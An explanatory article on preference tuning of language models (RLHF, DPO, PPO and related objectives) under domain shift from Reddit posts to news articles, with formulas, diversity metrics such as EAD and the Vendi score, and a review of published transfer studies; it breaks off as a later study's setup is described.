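# Preference tuning under domain shift: how well it transfers, and what pseudo-labelling does to output diversity

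## Preference tuning, domain shift and output diversity explained

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements of which of several answers is better. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so they usually cover only some of the tasks the model is later used for. For example, a team might have thousands of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each one, a person read a post and two summaries, then picked the better summary. The team now needs a model that summarises news. It has plenty of news articles, each with a human-written summary, but no comparisons between summaries of the same article.

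The team could tune the model on the Reddit comparisons and hope that the result carries over to news. It may, since any good summary should be accurate and short. But Reddit posts are informal and personal, unlike news summaries, and the model may have picked up habits that please Reddit readers but not news readers. The team could also have a larger model write news summaries and train its own model to prefer them. Its summaries might then be good but sound much alike. Both risks depend on how the tuning works, and the team needs a way to measure them.

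### How preference tuning works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call $\pi$ the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user wants.

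Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce those answers by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that people often find it easier and faster to rank answers than to write them, so developers also collect preference data. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a dispreferred answer $y_l$ (the loser). The Reddit dataset that Kirk and colleagues used contains about 64,000 of these pairs.

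To learn from pairs, one needs some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

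Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change these chances.

A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers typically take the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to score winners above losers by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The trained model can score any answer, including one that no person has read.

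The last stage trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

In words: expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the distance from a reference policy.

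- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. It is the only thing in the formula that changes.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and over answers that the model itself samples.
- $r_\phi$ is the reward model, now frozen.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally the SFT model.
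- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers sampled from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the model favours answers that the reference would rarely give.
- $\beta$ sets how much reward a given amount of departure must earn to be worthwhile.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, it is meant to keep the model's answers close to those in the reward model's training data, because the reward model is accurate only for similar answers and may give high scores to bad text that is very different. Second, it is meant to keep the outputs varied and stop the model from producing only a single high-scoring answer.

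Developers usually optimise this objective with reinforcement learning, and the whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From the objective to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation takes four steps.

First, find the best possible policy. For one prompt, the objective is the average over $y \sim \pi$ of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

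$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward. A small $\beta$ makes the reweighting severe. If the reference gives two summaries equal probability and one scores a single point higher, the optimal policy favours the better one by 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

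Second, turn the formula round so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is very expensive even to estimate.

The third step is to substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels.

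Fourth, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and choose the parameters that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss. For a given prompt, let $s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ be the score that the model in training implies for an answer $y$, without the $Z(x)$ term that cancelled. The loss is the average, over all recorded pairs, of

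$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both scores are zero and the loss for every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of a winner and halves that of its loser, with $\beta = 0.1$ the difference between their scores becomes 0.139 and the loss for that pair falls to 0.626. Each update raises the probability of winners relative to losers, with most weight on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

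DPO is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning is online, meaning the model keeps sampling new answers during training and the reward model scores them. Among the other objectives that matter for domain shift, KTO and ORPO are offline, and PPO and GRPO are online.

All of these formulas average over $\mathcal{D}$, which for the team in the example contains Reddit posts, so no news article enters the reward term or the KL penalty. The tuned model's behavior on news articles therefore depends on what its parameters share between the two tasks, and the formulas don't guarantee that tuning will make it better or worse.

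### Domain shift and four ways to respond

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), hereafter the domain-shift study, distinguishes a source domain, which has preference labels, from a target domain, where the model must perform well. The target domain has prompts and existing answers but no labels. Domain shift is the difference between the two domains, which may lie in topic, style or what counts as a good answer.

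A change in criterion is more serious than a change in topic. If only the topic changes, the source preferences still hold, and the risk is that the model applies them badly to unfamiliar text. If the criterion changes, even a model that has learned the source preferences perfectly will get some target answers wrong. For example, a cook and an engineer may want different explanations of why a pan smokes, and no amount of preference data from engineers will show what the cook wants.

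The domain-shift study compares four responses, which differ in the data for the two training stages.

| Response | Data for SFT | Data for preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only (do nothing about the shift) | Reddit summaries | Human comparisons of Reddit summaries |
| Mixed SFT | Reddit and news summaries | Human comparisons of Reddit summaries |
| Target-domain SFT | News summaries | Human comparisons of Reddit summaries |
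| Pseudo-labelling | News summaries written by a larger model | Machine-made pairs of news summaries |

Mixed SFT and target-domain SFT use the one resource the team already has, human-written news summaries. From these, the model can learn what news summaries look like, but not which of two is better. Training on them also affects the second stage, because the SFT model becomes the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues recommend, where possible, a reference policy that matches the model that wrote the answers in the pairs. When the pairs are Reddit summaries, a reference policy trained on news is not a close match.

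Pseudo-labelling is the only one of the four responses that gives the model any preference signal about news. It needs no human judges, because the summary from the larger model (the teacher) is always labelled as preferred and the existing human summary as dispreferred. Training on these labels encourages the smaller model (the student) to copy whatever the teacher does consistently, whether or not news readers would like it.

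### Win rate and generalisation gap

Open-ended prompts have no single correct answer, so researchers measure quality by comparison. A judge reads the prompt, the model's answer and a reference answer, and picks the better answer. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the model's answer wins. For summaries, the reference is the human-written summary from the dataset. The judge is now often another language model. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4, while Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano and shuffled the order of the two answers, because such judges can favour an answer based on its position.

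The generalisation gap is the source-domain win rate minus the target-domain win rate. If a tuned model wins 400 of 500 comparisons on Reddit posts (the source) and 275 of 500 on news articles (the target), its win rates are 80% and 55%, and its gap is 25 points. A large gap suggests that much of the model's improvement holds only on Reddit posts.

Anyone choosing a model for the target domain should look at the target win rate first and use the gap to help explain it. If the model won 40% of comparisons in both domains before tuning, its gap was zero even though it had learned nothing about preferences. Tuning then raised its win rate to 80% on Reddit and 55% on news, so the gap grew to 25 points while the model improved in both domains. A second tuned model that scores 60% on Reddit and 55% on news has a gap of only 5 points, but it is no better for someone who wants news summaries. A model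 can even reach a negative gap by getting worse on the source domain.

The two win rates are also measured against different references. If the human summaries in the news dataset are weak, any competent model will beat them often, and a 55% win rate on news may take less skill than 55% on Reddit. The gap between the two rates then partly reflects the difference in reference quality. Comparing several models on the same pair of datasets avoids most of this problem, because the references are the same for all of them. Kirk and colleagues also compare two models' answers directly and check how the result changes between domains.

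### Measuring how varied the outputs are

A win rate doesn't measure variety, so a model could win every comparison with summaries that all follow one pattern. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few similar answers; a mode is a peak in a probability distribution. The term was already used for generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, and *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes mode collapse as a known shortcoming of these networks. The usual example for chatbots, repeated in *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, is that ChatGPT seemed to have only a handful of jokes.

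Sameness can appear in two places. Per-input diversity is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ. Across-input diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. Kirk and colleagues define both for any measure $D$ that takes a set of texts and returns a number. They sample $K = 16$ answers to each of $N = 500$ prompts. Writing $O_i$ for the set of answers to prompt $i$ and $o_i$ for the first answer in that set,

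$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input} = D\big(\{o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_N\}\big)$$

A model that gives the same summary every time it is given a particular article, but a different and suitable summary for each article, has no per-input diversity and high across-input diversity. That might be acceptable for a news service. Low across-input diversity is stranger, since the articles themselves differ, and it suggests that the model applies one template to everything. The main diversity figures in the domain-shift study are per-input.

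Researchers report several measures for $D$ because no single one handles both differences in wording and differences in meaning well. Three invented summaries show the problem: (1) "The council approved the bridge on Monday." (2) "On Monday, councillors gave the new crossing the go-ahead." (3) "The council rejected the bridge on Monday." Summaries 1 and 2 share few words but mean the same thing, while 1 and 3 share almost every word but contradict each other.

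**Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD)** measure variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The older distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the total number, $C$. Longer texts repeat common words more and so score lower, even when the writer draws on the same vocabulary in the same way. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the divisor with the number of different items one would expect from $C$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

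$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

In a toy example with a vocabulary of 100 words, one text has 50 words, 36 of them different, and another has 200 words, 79 of them different. The old score, which divides the number of different words by the total, is 0.72 for the first text and 0.40 for the second. EAD is 0.91 for both. Kirk and colleagues average the score over n-grams of length one to five.

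The correction is weaker with realistic vocabularies than this example suggests. Liu and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. For sixteen summaries of 100 tokens each, or 1,600 tokens in total, the formula gives an expected 1,559 distinct tokens, so the adjusted score differs from the old one by less than 3%. If one model writes much longer summaries than another, some of the old bias probably remains in a per-input comparison.

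**Semantic diversity** measures how much outputs vary in meaning. A sentence-embedding model such as Sentence-BERT converts each output into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two outputs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs. For example, if a model writes three summaries of an article and the similarities between pairs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the semantic diversity is 0.2. A value near zero means that the outputs have nearly the same meaning, as measured by the embedding model.

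**Logical diversity** uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) runs an NLI classifier on pairs of chatbot replies, scores each pair 1 for a contradiction, 0 for neutral and −1 for an entailment, and sums the scores. Two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment give a total of 1. The domain-shift study instead uses the classifier's probabilities and reports one minus the average of (probability of entailment − probability of contradiction). A value near 0 means the outputs entail one another, 1 means they are neutral on balance, and a value above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments.

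Stasaski and Hearst designed the measure for casual conversation, where "I'd love to" and "No, thanks" are both reasonable replies to an invitation. But if two summaries of the same article contradict each other, at least one misreports it, so a high score is not desirable for summaries.

**The Vendi score** expresses diversity as a number of items. Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology, where an "effective number of species" describes how varied a population is. Put the pairwise similarities of $K$ outputs into a $K \times K$ table with ones on the diagonal, divide every entry by $K$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_K$ of the resulting matrix. These sum to one, as probabilities do, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

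$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 when all $K$ outputs are identical and $K$ when they are completely dissimilar. For summaries A, B and C above, the eigenvalues are about 0.868, 0.105 and 0.028, which gives a score of 1.58, or roughly the variety of one and a half completely dissimilar summaries.

The Vendi score's advantage over an average shows when outputs fall into groups. Suppose a large sample splits evenly into groups, with identical outputs inside each group and nothing in common between groups. As the number of groups doubles from two to four to eight, the average dissimilarity rises from about 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88, so each doubling raises it by less than the one before. The Vendi score equals the number of groups, so it rises from 2 to 4 to 8.

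Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use all four measures. They sample at a temperature of 0.6, whereas Kirk and colleagues and the domain-shift study sample at 1.0. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly, so the same model produces less varied text. Diversity scores measured at the two temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

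Sixteen unrelated paragraphs would also score highly on all four measures, even if only one of them was about the article. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality, and the same advice applies to the other three measures.

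## The first transfer tests, from Reddit posts to news articles

Reddit posts and news articles became a common pair for testing preference tuning under domain shift, largely because OpenAI used them in 2020 and later researchers reused its data. Four studies from 2020 to 2024 used this pair. They tuned models with at most about 7 billion parameters, which are weak by 2026 standards, so the scores below are mainly of historical interest.

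### Human feedback on Reddit summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarisers on TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a dataset of about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary written by the poster. They started with two GPT-3-style models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and put both through SFT. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. They then tuned the summarisers against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a model through many limited updates on answers it has just sampled.

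Preference tuning worked well on Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from the smaller model tuned on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model ten times its size.

The team then tested the same models, without further training, on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. The feedback models' summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news, which made direct comparisons difficult. Labellers therefore rated each summary from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent).

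| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, pretraining only, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, SFT and human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the dataset | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B Google model, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
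| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

SFT on Reddit summaries did not improve news summaries. The resulting model scored slightly below the pretrained model, which was given only a few examples in its prompt. Adding preference tuning on Reddit comparisons raised the score by 0.84 points, nearly to the level of a model trained on news summaries.

Some of the gain came from length. Labellers gave longer summaries higher marks, and the feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer than the SFT model's. The team estimated that an extra 100 characters was associated with 0.38 more points for the SFT model and 0.87 for the feedback model. At those rates, the difference in length accounts for 0.2 to 0.4 points of the 0.84-point gain.

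The last row of the table suggests a problem with the dataset, because copying the first three sentences of an article scored higher than every model and the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 143 of these ratings and found 20 where labellers rated the copied sentences at least three points above the reference summary. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed the reader had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article. Every later study that reports a win rate on CNN/DailyMail uses reference summaries of this kind.

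The reward model, trained only on Reddit data, also transferred to news. On pairs of news summaries, the 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. People must therefore apply much the same standards to both kinds of summary. The standards differed slightly, though, because the team told labellers rating news to care less about smooth sentences, since the reference summaries began as bullet points, and less about whether a summary matched the writer's purpose.

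The experiment does not show that comparisons improve a model more than demonstrations do for the same labelling effort. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. A fair test would put as many hours into writing excellent Reddit summaries for SFT, but the team judged that too expensive.

### DPO and PPO on the same articles

Three years later, Rafailov and colleagues repeated the transfer test on a small scale to see whether DPO would transfer as well as PPO. They used each method to tune the same SFT model, which was based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the results against the reference summaries, with a prompt that asked for conciseness because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. For news, they changed only "forum post" to "news article" in this prompt. They used the two sampling temperatures that had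 worked best on Reddit, 0 and 0.25. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token.

| Method | Win rate on Reddit, temperature 0 | Win rate on news, temperature 0 | Win rate on news, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

From Reddit posts to news articles, DPO's score at temperature 0 fell by 25 points and PPO's by 31, so DPO's lead grew from 4 points to 10. DPO also used less training data, since PPO was trained on additional Reddit posts that had no preference labels.

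The table has no row for the SFT model on news, so it doesn't show whether either kind of tuning improved or damaged news summaries. People checked GPT-4's judgments only on Reddit, where they agreed with GPT-4 on DPO's summaries 67% of the time and with each other 65% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues call the news result initial evidence and ask for a fuller study.

The result also depends on how well the researchers ran PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) identifies several factors that substantially improve PPO's performance, and finds that DPO performs worse when the model's own outputs differ from the answers in the preference data. DPO's 10-point lead over one PPO run is therefore weak evidence that it transfers better to new domains in general.

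### SFT, best-of-N sampling and RLHF side by side

Kirk and colleagues ran the first of these studies designed to find which training stage is responsible for generalisation. They compared SFT with full RLHF (SFT, then a reward model, then PPO) and with an intermediate method, best-of-N sampling.

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the SFT model generates $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The SFT model stays unchanged, but every request requires generating and scoring $N$ answers instead of generating just one.

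This procedure can only move so far from the SFT model. No answer can become more than $N$ times as probable as it was before, and Stiennon and colleagues, who also used the method, give its KL divergence from the SFT model as

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 16$, best-of-N has a divergence of 1.84 from the SFT model, while the 6.7B PPO model had a divergence of 14.0 from its SFT model. Best-of-N therefore optimises mildly, and it can only return answers the SFT model was already fairly likely to write.

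Best-of-N is therefore a useful control. If both RLHF and best-of-N beat SFT on new data, the improvement probably comes from the reward model, but if only RLHF does, it comes from something about reinforcement learning.

For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and comparisons. They tested SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 on Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles, with GPT-4 as the judge. In both domains, best-of-16 had the highest win rate, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did much worse on news, by similar amounts. RLHF therefore gave better news summaries than SFT but was no more robust to the change of domain.

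Kirk and colleagues conclude that the whole drop came from the SFT model's writing, because best-of-16 and SFT had the same generalisation gap. In best-of-16, the SFT model writes the summaries and the reward model chooses one. If both models had got worse on news, best-of-16 should have lost more than SFT alone. The reward model's accuracy did fall from 75.8% on Reddit pairs to 71.6% on news pairs, but some of that fall was unavoidable because people also agree with each other less about news summaries.

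Their second task was instruction following, where the prompts can ask for almost anything. For this they took ready-made models from AlpacaFarm, a research project that had put LLaMA 7B through the same stages. The SFT data were answers by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the preference data were human choices between the SFT model's answers. There were three test sets:

- new instructions generated in the same way as the training instructions, as the in-domain test;
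- AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from several public datasets, as a moderate shift;
- Sequential Instructions, which the researchers generated for this study, as a severe shift. Each prompt contains several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and then discussing its significance today.

RLHF performed best on all three sets, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. The three methods had about equal generalisation gaps on AlpacaEval, but RLHF had a much smaller gap than the others on Sequential Instructions. In direct comparisons, RLHF and best-of-16 each beat SFT slightly more often on AlpacaEval than on the in-domain test, by about 3.5 percentage points.

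Further experiments used OPT, another family of open models from Meta, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The shifts were all within Reddit. Models were trained on short posts and tested on long ones, trained on posts with more negative wording and tested on more positive ones, or trained on the relationships forum and tested on all the others. A separate reward model scored the outputs. At the largest size, best-of-N again beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT. The generalisation gap shrank more clearly for RLHF than for SFT as the models grew.

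Kirk and colleagues write in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger". Both tasks support this if generalising better means scoring higher on new data. If it means losing less performance than SFT, the support comes mainly from the one severe shift, and they acknowledge that on easier shifts RLHF did about the same as SFT or slightly worse.

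The news result is also somewhat uncertain. To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers had two people judge each model's summaries of 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles. On this small sample, the win rates against the reference summaries were as follows.

| Judge | Reddit: RLHF | Reddit: SFT | News: RLHF | News: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

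GPT-4 put RLHF 16 points ahead on news, while people saw no difference. Kirk and colleagues call the agreement good because people and GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 72% to 74% of individual news comparisons. With only 25 articles per model, the human comparison could easily have missed a real difference. OpenAI still has the better human evidence that preference tuning on Reddit helps with news. Its labellers gave the feedback model 5.25 and the SFT model 4.41.

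### The loss of variety

The same study measured how varied the summaries were, using the per-input and across-input scores for wording (EAD), meaning (semantic diversity) and logic (NLI). For LLaMA 7B, RLHF's per-input diversity was much lower than SFT's in wording and meaning, while the logical measure showed no meaningful difference. The OPT models gave the same picture for wording and meaning, averaged over the three Reddit splits:

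| OPT model size | Wording, per input: SFT | Wording, per input: RLHF | Meaning, per input: SFT | Meaning, per input: RLHF | Meaning, across inputs: SFT | Meaning, across inputs: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 350M | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
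| 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Per-input diversity fell sharply. Sixteen identical copies of a summary would score about 0.06 for wording, because only one sixteenth of the phrases would be new. The largest RLHF model scored 0.07, so it was writing almost the same summary sixteen times, even at temperature 1.0. Its score of 0.06 for meaning means that summaries of the same post had an average similarity of 0.94. The SFT model of the same size scored 0.45.

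The differences across inputs are much smaller. With LLaMA, RLHF scored slightly below SFT for diversity. Best-of-16 used the same reward model and was about as varied as SFT, or more so, in wording and meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence of mode collapse across inputs, meaning RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. The OPT results only partly support this. RLHF outputs were less varied in meaning than SFT outputs at the four smaller model sizes, but the two methods tied at 6.7 billion parameters.

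The researchers tried KL penalty coefficients ($\beta$) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and higher values gave less per-input diversity and generally lower win rates. The drop in diversity is unexpected because, under the formula for the optimal policy, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model nearer to the reference, and a very large $\beta$ should leave it about as varied as the SFT model. The most likely explanation is that PPO had not reached the optimum of its objective, but the study does not confirm this.

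### What the comparison cannot separate

Unlike SFT, RLHF uses extra human comparisons, learns from bad answers as well as good ones, and trains on answers that the model samples itself. Any of these could explain its better scores on new data. Best-of-16 also uses the comparisons but does not train on sampled answers, and it beat RLHF at summarisation. This points to the information in the comparisons as the main source of the gain on that task. RLHF beat best-of-16 at instruction following, which suggests that reinforcement learning added something. The two tasks also differ in their data and training details, and the researchers did not investigate why the ranking changed.

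They mention two possible explanations for RLHF's advantage but test neither. The first, from work on imitation learning in other settings, is that an agent trained on situations it reaches through its own actions can handle unfamiliar ones better than an agent that only copies an expert. The second is that SFT trains a model to make claims it has no basis for, which RLHF does not force it to do.

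The cause of the lost variety is just as unclear. The study's main per-input results cover only RLHF and SFT. An appendix chart of per-input diversity against win rate also includes best-of-16, but the researchers don't use it to separate the effect of favouring high-scoring answers from the effect of PPO. PPO was also the only preference tuning algorithm they tested, so the study doesn't show whether offline methods such as DPO have the same effect. The domain-shift study later compared five objectives on this point.

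The two headline findings come from different experiments. RLHF's smaller performance drop under a severe shift appeared in instruction following, but the diversity results are for summarisation, where all three methods had similar drops. The researchers also tried the diversity measures on the instruction-following models and saw no meaningful differences. They suspect that the measures suit short texts and are less reliable on RLHF's longer answers. The study therefore shows that RLHF raised win rates and reduced variety in summarisation, but not that a model must become less varied to withstand a severe shift.

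### Implicit and explicit reward models on shifted data

In both OpenAI's study and the one by Kirk and colleagues, a reward model trained on Reddit judged news summaries nearly as well as people do. DPO has no separate reward model, but an implicit reward can be calculated from the tuned model itself. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) asked whether this implicit reward works as well on new data as an explicit reward model does.

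The implicit reward of an answer is the score $s(y)$ inside the DPO loss. It is the log-probability that the tuned model assigns to the finished answer, minus the log-probability that its reference model assigns, multiplied by $\beta$. For example, suppose tuning raises the log-probability of summary A from −40 to −37 and lowers that of summary B from −33 to −34. With $\beta = 0.03$, the value that Lin and colleagues used, the implicit rewards are 0.09 and −0.03, so A ranks higher, even though the tuned model is still about 20 times as likely to write B. The answer with the higher implicit reward is therefore not always the one the model is more likely to write.

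The researchers measured accuracy, the percentage of labelled pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. They used three models that had already been through instruction tuning: Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from Google, and Mistral-7B. They trained each one both ways on one of three preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Chatbot Arena contains users' votes between two chatbots, and UltraFeedback contains answers from many models with GPT-4 as the judge. They then tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets, which included OpenAI's summaries. Averaging their results over the nine combinations of model and training set gives:

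| Reward | Accuracy on the training dataset's own test pairs | Accuracy on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |

The two kinds of reward were equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data both lost more than 10 points, and the implicit reward lost about 3 more than the explicit one. Lin and colleagues report this gap as an average drop of 3%, with a maximum of 7%. Among the nine combinations, the largest gap was 4.9 points, for Mistral-7B trained on HH-RLHF. On RewardBench, a separate collection of tests for reward models, the gap was 6.9 points for Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF.

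The explicit model was more accurate overall on unfamiliar data in all nine combinations, but the implicit reward did better on some individual test sets. With Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another dataset of chatbot answers. It also scored higher on RewardBench, with 60.1% compared with 56.3%.

Those datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so the researchers also tested each shift separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and tested on its comparisons of news summaries. To change the answers, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers for GPT-4 to compare. The explicit model did better under both shifts.

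A few points of accuracy affect any method that uses the reward to label new data. In iterative DPO, the model writes several answers to each new prompt (eight in this experiment), and a reward model picks the best and the worst as a new pair for another round of DPO. Lin and colleagues ran two such rounds with Gemma-2B and measured how often its answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length. Ordinary DPO had reached 10.1%. Two more rounds raised this to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the explicit reward.

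These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Rafailov and colleagues, whose DPO model wrote better news summaries than their PPO model, because ranking answers and writing them are different tests. Lin and colleagues mostly asked the tuned models to rank answers written by people or other models, and they did not train any model with PPO. A PPO model could start with the better reward model and still write worse summaries if the reinforcement learning went badly or pushed it towards answers that the reward model overrates.

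## Five objectives trained on one domain and tested on another

The earlier Reddit-to-news studies each compared only a few methods, using their own models and training settings, so their scores give little idea of which preference objective transfers best. Karouzos and colleagues, at the University of Sheffield, ran the same tests on DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same two models. They concluded that offline objectives specialise too much in the source domain, while online ones, especially GRPO, hold up better on the target. The scores support this for some of the methods but not for DPO.

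### Models, tasks and scoring

Both models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B, are open base models of modest size. The Allen Institute also publishes OLMo's pretraining data, so researchers can check whether it included the test texts. The team trained both models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

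| Task | Source domain (has human comparisons) | Target domain | Average prompt length, source / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts, 92,000 comparisons | CNN/DailyMail news articles | 310 / 760 tokens |
| Question answering | Questions on the AskEngineers forum | Questions on the AskCulinary forum | 155 / 120 tokens |
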